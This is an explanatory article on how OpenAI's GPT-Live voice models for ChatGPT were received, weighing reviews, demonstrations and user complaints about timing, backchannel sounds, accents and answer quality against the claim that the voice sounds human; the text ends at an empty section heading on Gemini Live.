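# How GPT-Live was received, and whether ChatGPT's voice can be told from a human's

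## What GPT-Live is and what changed in ChatGPT's voice

GPT-Live is a family of OpenAI models that take in and produce speech. Since 8 July 2026 they have powered ChatGPT Voice, the feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. OpenAI released two models together, GPT-Live-1, the default for Go, Plus and Pro subscribers, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users. They replaced Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI first showed in May 2024. Some outlets wrote that nobody could tell the new voice from a person's, while other outlets and many users found it better than before but still artificial in places. They disagreed partly because OpenAI changed several things at once.

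The rollout began worldwide in the iPhone and Android apps and on ChatGPT.com. In *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI wrote that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like Voice and Dictation. That figure is an upper limit on the audience for GPT-Live, since Dictation only turns a recording into text for the user to edit and send. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the July launch covered only consumer plans, so company and university accounts did not get GPT-Live at first. GPT-Live could not handle live video or screen sharing, so OpenAI kept Advanced Voice Mode available for those. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, reported that the company sees the release as a step towards people using AI mostly by talking to it.

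### From a chain of models to one continuous stream

ChatGPT has had three voice designs, and a short pause shows how they differ. Suppose a user says "Which trains to Leeds on Friday get in before", stops for a second to remember when the meeting starts, and then adds "half past ten". A person listening would wait, because the sentence is unfinished and the speaker's tone probably shows that too.

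The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. A speech-to-text model transcribed what the user said, a large language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. Engineers call this a cascaded system. It needs a rule for deciding when the user has finished speaking, because the language model can't start replying until the message is complete. The usual rule is to wait for a stretch of silence. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes developers spending years tuning silence thresholds and guessing whether a pause means that the speaker is done or only thinking.

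If the threshold is half a second, the system ends the turn at "before", transcribes the incomplete question, and sends it to the language model. The user says "half past ten" while the model is already processing the fragment, and a voice later reads out an answer to the incomplete question. A threshold of a second and a half would allow for this pause, but it would also add a second and a half of silence after every finished question before the language model began. A plain transcript also omits tone, so the language model never receives the cue that would have led a person to wait. OpenAI describes the results as slow and stilted.

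Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with a single model that processed and generated audio directly. This cut the delay and made conversation smoother. The model was still turn-based. It waited for the user to stop before replying, and it still used silence to detect the stop. In the train example, it could make the same mistake at "before", and because it replied faster, it would cut the user off sooner. Background noise could confuse it in the same way. Engadget recalled in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* that the feature seemed impressive when it launched in the summer of 2024, but that its limitations became more noticeable over time.

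GPT-Live makes ChatGPT's voice full-duplex, a telecommunications term for a channel that carries signals both ways at once, as a telephone does but a walkie-talkie doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the launch, defines full-duplex as listening and responding continuously instead of waiting for a clearly defined turn to end. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool such as web search.

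So when the user stops at "before", the model takes the silence as input, along with the words and the sound of the voice up to that point, and doesn't have to wait for a timer to run out. It can stay quiet or make a small sound of acknowledgement. If the silence continues, it can ask "before what time?", and because it is still taking in audio, it can break off if the user starts talking again at that moment.

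GPT-Live still has to judge whether a silence is an invitation to speak, so The Batch goes a little too far in concluding that full-duplex design makes the old guess about pauses redundant. The model now makes that judgement repeatedly, with more information and a chance to correct itself, but it can still get it wrong. OpenAI warns in its help article, *ChatGPT Voice*, that interruptions still happen, especially with long pauses, background noise or audio from another speaker. The model may start talking during a long pause even if the user has asked it to wait. OpenAI also says that the model works best with one person at a time and may answer when people in the room are speaking to each other.

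The best figure for the improvement comes from Speak, an OpenAI customer whose software tutors people in foreign languages. In early evaluations, Speak found that GPT-Live-1 cut interruptions of its learners by almost 80 per cent compared with earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI published this in a sales announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), and language learners hesitate more than most people do. Still, the figure directly measures the fault in the train example, and it suggests that the fault became much rarer but did not go away.

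GPT-Live can also translate simultaneously, which a model that has to wait for its turn cannot do. At press briefings before the launch, it spoke a running translation while the presenter was still talking, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time*.

### Backchannels

Listeners often say "mhmm", "yeah" or "right" while someone is talking, and the speaker carries on without treating the sound as an attempt to take over. Linguists call these sounds backchannels. Advanced Voice Mode couldn't use them because it had to wait until the user's turn was over before it could speak.

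GPT-Live makes short sounds such as "mhmm" while the user is talking. OpenAI presents them as a way to show users that ChatGPT is following along. They are probably the most conspicuous new sign of humanlike behaviour, because older voice assistants were silent at those moments. Whether they help depends on their timing, since a well-placed "mhmm" goes almost unnoticed but one that lands in the middle of a word, or comes too often, is distracting.

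A user can also say "yeah", laugh, or ask the model to slow down while it is answering, and the model has to determine whether to stop or continue. In the September announcement, OpenAI encouraged people to try this by laughing, hesitating and saying a few words to somebody nearby.

### Delegation: one model talks while another works

GPT-Live makes choices many times a second, which leaves it little time to think hard. It handles the conversation itself, but when a question calls for a web search, careful reasoning or several steps of work, it passes the task to a stronger text model in the background. OpenAI calls this delegation. At launch, the stronger model was GPT-5.5.

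In the train example, GPT-Live would send the timetable search to GPT-5.5 and keep the conversation going, perhaps by asking whether the user minds changing trains. When the result comes back, GPT-Live works it into what it is saying. The two models share the context of the conversation, according to The Batch, but OpenAI runs them separately, so it can replace the background model without rebuilding the voice model.

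Atty Eleti, who leads the ChatGPT voice product, told reporters that people do the same: "We keep the conversation going while we think in the background." The comparison is loose, because a person who chats while trying to remember something does both with one mind, while ChatGPT uses two models. The model that fills the gap does not yet have the answer the other is looking for, so it can only offer small talk, a clarifying question or a notice that a search is under way. Such notices can get repetitive, and in October OpenAI gave the voice a wider range of short phrases for them.

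Delegation mattered most for answer quality. The software developer Simon Willison, who had preview access for a few weeks, noted in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that the previous voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. People who spoke to ChatGPT had been getting answers from a much older model than people who typed did. OpenAI's score for voice rose from 0.7 to 75.2 per cent on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, not how a voice sounds.

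OpenAI runs another layer of software alongside both models to check input and output as they unfold, because in a continuous conversation the system cannot inspect a whole reply before the user hears any of it. If the checks detect unsafe content, the system can steer or cut off the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

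### The voices

ChatGPT's nine voices kept their names: Arbor, Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper, Maple, Sol, Spruce and Vale. OpenAI describes each in a few words (Cove is "composed and direct", Maple "cheerful and candid"). It says it remastered all nine for GPT-Live but did not explain what that involved. Users can choose only from these nine, and OpenAI has added safeguards meant to prevent the model from imitating a real person's voice.

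How good the voice sounds also depends on the language. OpenAI said at launch that it had optimised GPT-Live for some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT, and that users might hear a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain others. Listeners in some countries could therefore hear a convincing native speaker while others heard a fluent foreigner.

Outsiders can say little about how OpenAI achieved any of this. According to The Batch, the information OpenAI had not disclosed at launch included the models' size, architectural details, training data and measured response times.

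### Earlier systems and later updates

OpenAI did not invent full-duplex speech models. Kyutai, a Paris research laboratory, released Moshi in 2024 and described it as the first real-time full-duplex spoken large language model. In January 2026, Nvidia released PersonaPlex, a publicly downloadable model based on Moshi. Delegation was not new either, as Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, had already paired a model that converses in the foreground with one that reasons in the background. OpenAI put the combination in front of a mass audience by default, which is why an argument that might have stayed among speech researchers reached the general press.

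The product has kept changing since then, so the date of a review matters. On 23 July OpenAI brought GPT-Live to the ChatGPT desktop app. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* that people can also use it there with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and keep talking while software agents carry out the work. On 9 September OpenAI changed the background models to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan. A day later it opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products, including telephone lines. On 15 October it introduced GPT-Live-1.1, with more natural accents across languages and new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish.

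OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice Mode on 11 December 2026, along with Standard, the older voice option that transcribes speech before it replies. Only live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced for now. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reported OpenAI's statement that voice use had nearly doubled since the release of GPT-Live and that nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses the new models. The growth is some sign that people like them, though OpenAI also brought voice to more devices and account types over the same months. The near-universal share is weaker evidence, since GPT-Live is the default.

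### Three things "sounds human" can mean

A reviewer who writes that ChatGPT sounds human may be referring to the voice's timbre, accent and intonation, which a listener could judge from a ten-second recording. The remastered voices and the October accents are relevant to these qualities. Full-duplex design matters much less, because a recording of a single sentence contains no exchange between speakers.

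The claim may instead be about timing, meaning how long the voice takes to reply, whether it waits through a pause, when it says "mhmm" and what happens when both speakers talk at once. A voice can sound human without having conversational timing, as in a recorded station announcement. A bad phone line can also make a friend sound like a robot even though the timing is still recognizably human. Most of what was new in July concerned timing, which a listener can judge properly only by having a conversation, or at least hearing one.

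The claim may instead be about whether the words are ones a person would choose. Delegation makes the voice more humanlike in one way, because better answers remove the blunders that used to mark the speaker as a machine. It also makes the voice less humanlike, because hardly anyone could go from graduate-level chemistry to the Leeds timetable to a bedtime story in whatever order the user likes, however natural each sentence sounds.

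## The view that ChatGPT now sounds like a person

Albert Żurek stated this view very strongly in *ChatGPT mówi teraz jak człowiek. Nie rozpoznasz, że to bot* (2026), which Spider's Web published in Poland on 9 July, the day after the launch. The title means "ChatGPT now talks like a human. You won't recognise that it's a bot." Żurek wrote in the introduction that ChatGPT could now converse just as people do and that the difference was hard to notice.

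### Headlines that came from the announcement

Żurek wrote that conversations with the old voice had seemed exceptionally artificial because neither side could interrupt the other, whereas people can talk and listen at the same time. GPT-Live can also do this.

The article summarises OpenAI's announcement. Żurek did not describe any conversation with GPT-Live or any test in which listeners guessed whether a voice was human. Near the end, Żurek claimed much less than at the start, writing only that the reader's next conversation with ChatGPT should be more human. A voice can sound more human than Advanced Voice Mode and still be easy to recognise as a machine's.

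OpenAI claimed less than Żurek did. It wrote that GPT-Live makes talking with AI "feel much more like having a real conversation", and mentioned AI as fluid and responsive as another person only as a vision for the future. Żurek also left out OpenAI's warning about accents in certain languages, which mattered to an audience that would mostly be speaking Polish. OpenAI had not specified which languages it had optimised most, as eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* (2026) pointed out, so Polish readers could not tell from the announcement how well the voice would speak their language.

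Other writers made similar claims while explaining what OpenAI had released. Torres (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live Voice That Talks Like a Person*, compared the old voice to leaving a voicemail and the new one to a phone call. The comparison describes full-duplex speech reasonably well, but it doesn't show that the voice sounds human, since people also have phone calls with machines. Mangalam (2026), writing on launch day, was more cautious and used "could" in the title *ChatGPT Live could make talking to AI feel straight out of the movies*.

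### What people heard when they used it

Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior editor for AI, heard GPT-Live-1 in a demonstration that OpenAI ran. In his article *ChatGPT's 'smartest voice model ever' is rolling out to everyone today* (2026), he wrote that it sounded "much more natural" than ChatGPT's previous voice model. An OpenAI employee asked the model to stay silent until somebody addressed it as "Chat", and it did. It also filled the time while GPT-5.5 was looking something up with remarks like "let me just check that for you", which Barlow thought kept the conversation flowing. These points are mostly about timing, and OpenAI chose the tasks. Barlow was comparing GPT-Live with the old voice and didn't suggest that it would pass for a person.

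Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations*, published a month later on 9 August, is better evidence. Its writer usually prefers typing and hadn't thought much about the new voice before having "a few long-drawn conversations" with it. The writer was most impressed by "how quickly I stopped thinking about the fact" that the other speaker was an AI. ChatGPT no longer cut in mid-sentence, and the writer didn't have to wait awkwardly for it to finish before speaking again. During longer questions, GPT-Live almost seemed to anticipate what the writer was about to say.

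The Engadget writer did not say how many minutes the conversation lasted or what language it was in, though the article is in English. The praise is nearly all for timing, with nothing about accent or timbre, and the writer ranked the model's intelligence below the ease of conversation. The writer also tried the Medium and High settings, which let the model think for longer. Only paying users get those settings, so this was GPT-Live-1 and not the free version. They added "a split second or two" before an answer, but the writer thought the conversation flowed just as naturally. A couple of extra seconds before each answer would be noticeable between two people, so the writer was probably judging whether the conversation was comfortable, which is an easier standard than whether it was just like one with a person.

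AInauten's *I tested ChatGPT's Live Voice upgrade, and it almost felt human*, a short digest of a ZDNET tester's article, reports that ChatGPT sounded almost human at moments because of shorter pauses, smoother turn-taking and small listening cues. Another AInauten digest of the same test credits the model with a stronger voice, better follow-ups and better timing, which would touch on all three meanings of "sounds human". But that digest describes the assistant as still recognisably synthetic. The first digest does not give the language or length of the conversations. A digest can also leave out a tester's qualifications, so this account deserves less weight than Engadget's, even though the two largely agree.

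The testimony that seems most striking comes from *HOW TO: Use ChatGPT Voice*, in a technology columnist's newsletter, jjtechish. The columnist had used the voice Vale, for its British accent, and had several times "forgotten that I was talking to it in the first place". This could mean forgetting that the other speaker was a machine. It could also mean forgetting that a session was open, since the columnist goes on to warn readers that the microphone stays live until they end the session. That would show only that the voice is unobtrusive. The columnist was also comparing it with a low standard, set by Apple's assistant Siri, which "mangles simple requests", and years of other disappointing voice products.

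Others liked the conversation more than the voice. Willison, in his link blog for 8 July 2026, called the new model "very impressive" and described talking to it for an hour while walking the dog. He had mostly given up on the old voice because the model behind it was too weak for brainstorming, so much of his enthusiasm was for better answers. He did not write that the new model sounded like a person, and during the preview it had annoyed him by laughing at things he hadn't meant as jokes.

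In Tom's Guide's *I planned an entire weekend getaway using ChatGPT’s voice mode*, Amanda Caswell describes using it to plan a family trip. She began as if talking to a friend, asking for a long weekend for five people within about three hours' drive of New Jersey and for less than $2,000. ChatGPT paused and asked follow-up questions, as a friend or a travel agent might, instead of replying with a long list of links. This is evidence for the third meaning, that the words are ones a person would choose, and to some extent for timing. David Nield's TechRadar article, *I've spent hours with ChatGPT's new voice mode and am already impressed*, appeared a day after the launch and at least shows that some reviewers had used the voice for longer than a demonstration lasts.

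These reports make a better case than Żurek did. People who talk to ChatGPT on a walk or in the kitchen want to have a conversation and aren't trying to catch it out. It used to remind them that it was a machine by cutting them off, making them wait for their turn and giving dated answers. GPT-Live does these things much less. Two of the people it won over had low expectations, one because they preferred typing and the other because voice assistants had let them down for years. If people can talk to it for an hour without being reminded that it is a machine, one could say that it sounds like a person for everyday purposes.

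The weakness of this case is that a reviewer can forget that a speaker is a machine and still be able to tell it from a person. People watching a dubbed film soon stop noticing that the lips don't match the words, but they could spot the mismatch if asked to look. All of these reviewers knew from the start that the voice belonged to an AI, and none had to decide whether it was human. Most of their articles are also guides to using the feature, which a journalist who found the voice irritating would be less likely to write.

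### What OpenAI's own people said

Atty Eleti, the head of the voice product, described having 30- to 40-minute conversations with it on walks, eWeek reported. Eleti was promoting the product, and the argument was mainly about usefulness. Axios quoted Eleti as saying that people could use voice to "manage increasingly complex, long-running, agentic work", meaning tasks that software carries out over many steps. Someone might happily spend 40 minutes giving instructions to an obviously artificial voice if it completed the tasks. eWeek did not say which language Eleti spoke, which matters because the voice had a heavy American accent when OpenAI demonstrated it in Hindi.

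Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reacted more warmly, according to the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网). The title of its article, *ChatGPT语音大升级，奥特曼：既神奇也真实* (2026), means roughly "Big upgrade to ChatGPT's voice; Altman: both magical and real". The quotation appears only in the headline, and Ifeng does not say what Altman had been listening to, for how long or in which language. The Chinese word for "real", *zhenshi*, could mean that the voice was lifelike or that such a thing now exists, so it is hard to assign the remark to any of the three meanings.

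The Ifeng article, which the technology outlet ifanr supplied, is one of the warmest statements of this view. Its writer imagines GPT-Live saying "mm, I'm listening" with a slight hesitation, and concludes that people may need a "person" who never gets impatient more than they need an all-powerful god. As in Poland, OpenAI's claims became stronger when repeated. OpenAI had written that ChatGPT was better at focusing on the user's voice in a noisy place, but the Chinese article said it could pick out the user precisely on a loud street and would no longer interrupt because of noise.

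### Similar praise in 2024 and 2025

Altman had said much the same about Advanced Voice Mode. In a blog post just after OpenAI first showed it in May 2024, he wrote that it "feels like AI from the movies" and that he was still a bit surprised it was real. He also said it had "human-level response times and expressiveness". These remarks appear in *Chatgpt voice mode gpt4o upgrades* on The Verge Today, a site that copies articles from the technology outlet The Verge. Two years later, Mangalam's headline also compared GPT-Live to the movies.

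Journalists were impressed in 2024 as well. *I finally saw a live demo of ChatGPT-4o Voice*, a Tom's Guide article about seeing the feature in person at a Paris conference, called it if anything "underhyped", though its writer had already helped to hype it. Romain Huet, then OpenAI's head of developer experience, had the voice address a hall with room for more than 400 people, then do it again with more enthusiasm and in French, which it spoke with an American accent.

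That summer, users posted recordings, which are more useful than a reviewer's impressions because other people can listen and disagree. The Verge Today's *Openai chatgpt advanced voice mode demo accents language* describes clips in which ChatGPT imitated a voice over an intercom, corrected French pronunciation and told an emotional story in Turkish. The article calls the voice in the intercom clip "clear and emotive" and notes that it handled interruptions well. Some Turkish listeners thought the accent in the story didn't sound native. Clips like these are good evidence about timbre and accent, but they may not be typical, because users can choose which ones to post.

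When the feature became generally available to paying subscribers, after months of delay, it was more restrained than the demonstrations had been. Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reported that it avoided human-like expressions. By contrast, OpenAI began releasing GPT-Live on the day it was announced, and the Engadget writer was praising the product that subscribers had.

People also had long conversations with ChatGPT before it could say "mhmm". In O'Reilly's *I Actually Chatted with ChatGPT*, a user described hour-long chats in the car with an earlier ChatGPT voice, including one about how to organise almost 30 years of files for backup. Willison's hour with the dog and Eleti's walks are therefore weak evidence of what changed in 2026.

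In June 2025, OpenAI upgraded the intonation of Advanced Voice Mode for paying users, and the voice made headlines again. Windows Report's *ChatGPT’s Voice Just Got a Major Upgrade* called it "spooky" how human the voice sounded and compared the change to going from a monotone audiobook to a friend telling a story. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Voice just got a huge upgrade* took it as a sign that talking to an AI might soon feel as natural as chatting with a friend. It also suggested the update might win over people who had found ChatGPT "too robotic", although Altman had compared the voice to the movies a year earlier.

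### Did the voice improve, or did reviewers get used to it?

One explanation is that reviewers get used to each version, its faults start to bother them, and the next version sounds human because they compare it with the last one. Some writers' recollections of the old voice in 2026 support this. Żurek wrote that users had not been able to interrupt it, and Torres wrote that it would usually finish its thought before acknowledging them. Yet Beebom had found in 2024 that it supported interruptions, and The Verge's writer had been impressed by this ability in clips from that summer. OpenAI also changed its description of the model. Altman had credited it with human-level response times, but in the 2026 announcement OpenAI said its back-and-forth felt rigid.

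Both descriptions can be accurate. Windows Report cited an average response time of 320 milliseconds for Advanced Voice Mode, which is close to how quickly people reply. The old voice was fast enough but bad at judging when to speak, and people may have noticed this only once slow replies were no longer the main problem.

The other explanation is that each version really did sound more like a person. OpenAI made the speech faster and more expressive in 2024, improved its intonation in 2025, and added the ability to listen while speaking in 2026. The praise changed accordingly. Reviewers in 2025 wrote about sarcasm and emphasis, whereas the Engadget writer wrote about pauses and interruptions.

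That match would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had described the voice independently. In June 2025, Tom's Guide attributed the phrases "subtler intonation" and "realistic cadence" to OpenAI, and TechRadar and Windows Report used some of the same words as their own description. A reviewer who has just read what is new will listen for it. Side-by-side comparisons are better evidence because they don't rely on memory of the old voice, and OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode by roughly three to one.

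So the improvement was probably real, and adaptation helps to explain why writers used the word "human" each time. But we can't infer from either how far the voice still has to go. Barlow's reviews of both upgrades are the most helpful on that question. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade to its Advanced Voice Mode*, Barlow asked the 2025 voice to say something sarcastic and found it much more expressive than Gemini Live, Google's rival, but decided that it wouldn't yet fool anybody into thinking it was a person. In July 2026, Barlow called GPT-Live much more natural than its predecessor but didn't say whether it could pass for a person.

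## The view that it does not yet sound natural in every case

Simon Willison talked to GPT-Live for an hour and came away impressed. But during the preview, the model kept interrupting him to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes. He wrote that it felt "rude and condescending".

Willison later found the passage in his transcripts that he thinks prompted the laugh. He had asked where owls are before dusk, then added, "The owls exist, right? Are they hiding in holes? Where are they hiding?" In writing, the short questions and sudden doubt that owls exist read a little like a comedy routine. A friend might also have laughed, but would probably have heard from his voice that he wanted an answer. GPT-Live missed this, although it also takes in the sound of the voice.

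The old voice could also have laughed at the remark by mistake, but only after Willison had finished speaking. GPT-Live's full-duplex design let it interrupt his question with a laugh, which is ruder than a misplaced laugh at the start of an answer.

Willison called this "a pretty obscure bug" and reported it to OpenAI. As far as he could tell, the company made some tweaks and the laugh became "less likely to happen", though he didn't write that it had gone. Making the model less likely to laugh at owls will probably also make it laugh at fewer real jokes.

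### Speaking at the wrong moment

Other people were complaining within hours of the launch. On the morning of 9 July, the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang (字母榜) wrote in *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* ("OpenAI's new voice model has annoyed its users first", 2026) that the response did not seem very good. It also described online opinion as fairly polarised. Some people saw great potential in the update and thought it might change many people's habits if they could use it for programming, which OpenAI made possible two weeks later.

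The article is good evidence that some people disliked the voice immediately, but weaker evidence of how it performs in use. It appeared shortly before 9 a.m. in China on the day ChatGPT was due to get the feature, so few of the commenters could have talked to GPT-Live for long, and some had probably heard only OpenAI's demonstrations. Zimubang thought it was too early for firm conclusions, partly because OpenAI's tests compared GPT-Live only with OpenAI's older voice.

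The day after the launch, Gizmodo passed on a more specific complaint in *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*, from a user who had found that GPT-Live would not stop saying things like "mhm" and "yeah" while they were talking. Its writer remarked that ChatGPT seemed to have built "an interrupting machine". But OpenAI had written in its announcement, "If you ask it to stay quiet and listen, it will", and Graham Barlow of TechRadar had watched the model do so in a demonstration.

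Both reports could be true. In Barlow's demonstration, the model had to stay out of a conversation until somebody called it "Chat". The user in Gizmodo's article was already talking to it and wanted it to listen without making a sound. A person asked to be quiet and listen might also keep murmuring "mhm" without thinking of that as talking.

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, admired GPT-Live but made the same complaint. *The First True AI Chatbot* describes a 20-minute conversation about black holes in which the two speakers found a natural rhythm. After a day's use, though, Siegler thought GPT-Live was "still not perfect" and used too many "mhmms" and "yeahs". Siegler's criticism counts for more than the first-morning reactions because it followed a long conversation and came from someone inclined to like the result. It also suggests that part of the problem is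 how often GPT-Live murmurs. People differ in how much murmuring they want from a listener, so a default that reassures one user will irritate another.

Interruptions annoyed people before GPT-Live too. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complained that Advanced Voice Mode kept cutting in. Its writer argued that a real conversation partner knows when someone is pausing to think and when they have finished. The writer knew that the speaker was software, but still reacted to each interruption as if to a person with "no social awareness", and called it rude, as Willison did two years into the product's life. A voice that sounds more human may make this reaction stronger, since people don't usually expect manners from something that sounds like a machine.

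The mechanism behind the interruptions has changed, however. Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that OpenAI's earlier systems used a tiny separate model, called a turn detector, to guess when a user had finished speaking. GPT-Live has no turn detector, and the voice model itself determines when to speak.

That gives the model better information for each decision, but it also makes far more decisions. OpenAI says only that there are many per second. Suppose there are five. In a ten-minute conversation, the model then decides 3,000 times whether to speak, and if it gets one decision in a thousand wrong, it makes three mistakes. A turn-based system might detect 60 silences in the same ten minutes, and it would make three mistakes if it got one in 20 wrong. So a model can have very good judgement and still say "mhmm" in the wrong place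 several times in one conversation. These figures are illustrative, and real mistakes would tend to come in clusters, because a model that has misread a moment will probably still be misreading it a fifth of a second later.

Evidence from Speak, the language-tutoring company, suggests that GPT-Live's judgement about pauses more than makes up for this. But a turn-based voice couldn't murmur or laugh while the user was speaking, so GPT-Live could only do worse on unwanted murmurs and laughs.

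OpenAI can make such sounds rarer, as it seems to have done with the laugh, but it can't eliminate badly timed ones while the model can speak during the user's turn. The forum poster proposed a cruder remedy, letting users hold a finger on the screen until they wanted an answer. This would work well, but talking to the model would be like using a walkie-talkie instead of a telephone. In September, OpenAI gave outside developers more control over how the voice speaks and acts in their own products. A company that runs a telephone line for bereaved customers, for example, would have good reason to want fewer interjections than a game maker.

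### Stalls and slow searches

GPT-Live can also be silent at the wrong moment, though one reviewer liked how it handled a speaker's pauses. *GPT-Live实测* (2026) is a hands-on review published on 10 July by the Chinese technology outlet Leikeji (雷科技). When the reviewer got stuck halfway through a sentence, GPT-Live waited quietly for a while before asking a question. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, was more likely to jump in, even though ByteDance had announced improvements to how it handled such pauses.

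When GPT-Live was speaking, it occasionally stalled audibly in the middle of an answer or made an unnatural turn. The reviewer noticed small changes in the on-screen text and suspected that GPT-5.5, the model working in the background, was revising its answer as it wrote. Such revisions would be barely noticeable to a reader, but they would force GPT-Live to stop or change course if it had already begun the sentence.

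This is a reasonable guess, but Uberti and Malkani give another reason why the text might change. GPT-Live works with a continuous stream of sound, while the ChatGPT app shows a conversation as separate messages, so OpenAI's servers have to keep working out who said what. As more speech arrives, the newest message can change in its wording, its timing and even the name of the speaker. The revisions the Leikeji reviewer saw may have been the app correcting its transcript, which would not make the voice stumble.

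The stall could have started somewhere else. According to Uberti and Malkani, any delay in sending, processing or generating the sound can become an audible pause or a flaw in the audio. Older systems sent each reply as a block and could tolerate some variation in arrival time, but GPT-Live has to deliver every short slice of sound on schedule. When some slices arrive late over the network, the software slightly stretches the sound it already has to cover the gap, then plays the next part a little fast to catch up. OpenAI intends this to be too subtle to notice, and it probably usually is, but on a bad connection a listener might blame the voice for a drawl that the network caused.

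To reduce this problem, OpenAI ran GPT-Live silently alongside Advanced Voice Mode before the launch, on a growing share of real conversations, so that engineers could find faults without users hearing them. Among other things, they found that connecting people to distant computers added delay, so they moved the processing closer to users. They also rewrote the software that handles the sound, which cut the share of slices of audio that fell short of a certain standard of smoothness from half to one in 20. This kind of fault is now much rarer, but users' experiences can still differ depending on where they are and how good their connection is.

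Searches cause longer waits. GPT-Live can keep talking while the background model works, but Uberti and Malkani admit that it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". OpenAI starts the background model at the beginning of each session and feeds it the conversation so far, so that it is ready before anyone asks a hard question. Siegler still noticed drawn-out "let me checks", and guessed that some of the "mhmms" were also there to cover delays. He pointed out that people do the same thing. However, a person who says "let me think" before every other answer soon begins to sound evasive. In October, OpenAI introduced a wider range of phrases, which makes these fillers less repetitive but doesn't make the searches any faster.

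### Accents

The Leikeji reviewer probably won't use ChatGPT's voice regularly, because of its stalls and its Chinese pronunciation. The voice still sounded more like a foreigner speaking Chinese, which the reviewer found slightly awkward, and it was far behind Doubao's best-known voice. The upgrade had not changed this. The reviewer could choose between the Instant, Medium and High settings, so the accent was not due to the smaller model that free users get.

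OpenAI had warned of such accents at launch, and listeners had already noticed them in Advanced Voice Mode's French and Turkish in 2024. The fault therefore lasted through at least two generations, while reviewers writing in English praised each one for sounding more human than the last. Their reviews alone would give too favourable an idea of how the voice sounds to speakers of other languages.

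The accent doesn't depend on the full-duplex design, so OpenAI can improve it without changing how the model converses. It began doing this in October with GPT-Live-1.1, which added new voices for six languages, including Hindi but not Chinese or Polish. The Leikeji review describes the July version, so Chinese may sound better now, but Hindi speakers have more reason to expect a large improvement.

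An accent is a strong objection to the claim that ChatGPT speaks every language naturally, but a weaker one to the claim that people could mistake it for a human, unless the accent shifts or combines features that no human learner would combine. "Like a foreigner speaking Chinese" describes a person, and a listener in Shanghai could find the voice unpleasant and still believe that somebody from Ohio was on the line.

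### Wrong answers and missing context

Some users expose the voice as artificial through what it says. The TikTok user Husk, who makes videos of ChatGPT's voice failing at simple tasks, asked the new model how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". It answered two instead of four, and said goodbye very awkwardly when Husk ended the conversation. Another user asked GPT-Live-1 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", a question made famous by chatbots' repeated failures, and it also answered incorrectly. An OpenAI engineer shared Husk's video and commented with a single swear word.

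Gizmodo conceded that Husk wasn't testing any of the new features. Miscounting letters has no bearing on timbre or timing, but it does bear on whether the words are ones a person would choose. Adults often make mistakes, but one who can explain black holes for 20 minutes can also spell "seventeen". That mismatch in ability makes the speaker sound like a machine more than the error itself does.

Delegation may help explain this fault. Gizmodo noted that most AI models could answer the strawberry question by July. GPT-Live passes hard questions to a stronger model, but a question about one short word doesn't look hard, so it may have answered by itself. If so, better background models alone won't fix the fault, because GPT-Live would also have to get better at recognising which questions it can't answer by itself.

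A good answer can also sound unnatural if it gives more detail than most people want when they ask a casual question. When the Leikeji reviewer asked GPT-Live how it differed from Doubao and Google's Gemini, it gave a detailed and largely accurate comparison of the companies' technology and strategy. Doubao kept its answers short, even when the reviewer asked for more. Leikeji counted the fuller answer in GPT-Live's favour, and it is better for someone who wants information. But the reviewer also suggested that ByteDance limits Doubao on purpose, so that its voice mode feels like an ordinary phone call.

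Other users miss the ChatGPT they know from typing. The forum post *Voice mode y liveI want to add serious feedback* complains that the assistant became less accurate and less personal when a serious written chat moved into voice. It seemed to lose track of the user's memory and custom instructions, the standing requests that ChatGPT is supposed to follow in every conversation. The user preferred Standard Voice, which read ordinary written replies aloud, and described the newer voice as a separate layer inserted into the conversation.

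The writer's phrase "current ChatGPT Voice/Live experience" may well mean GPT-Live, which the app labels "Live", but one user's account can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI says that its voice feature supports memory, and the background model receives the conversation from the start of the session. But GPT-Live does have a separate layer in the sense that the writer meant, because one model does the talking and another writes the harder answers. A user may therefore notice a change of character between small talk and a researched reply. People who feel this way want ChatGPT to sound like the same assistant, and their complaint isn't that it sounds too little like a person. They will soon lose the alternative, since OpenAI is about to retire Standard.

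Siegler didn't want a perfect imitation of a person either, and likes knowingly talking to a computer because it will follow any change of subject, and because asking a human question after question about black holes might seem weird or pushy. A voice that acted bored or asked to change the subject would be more lifelike but less useful. OpenAI therefore has little reason to remove every sign that the speaker is a machine, even if it could.

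### The comparison with Gemini Live

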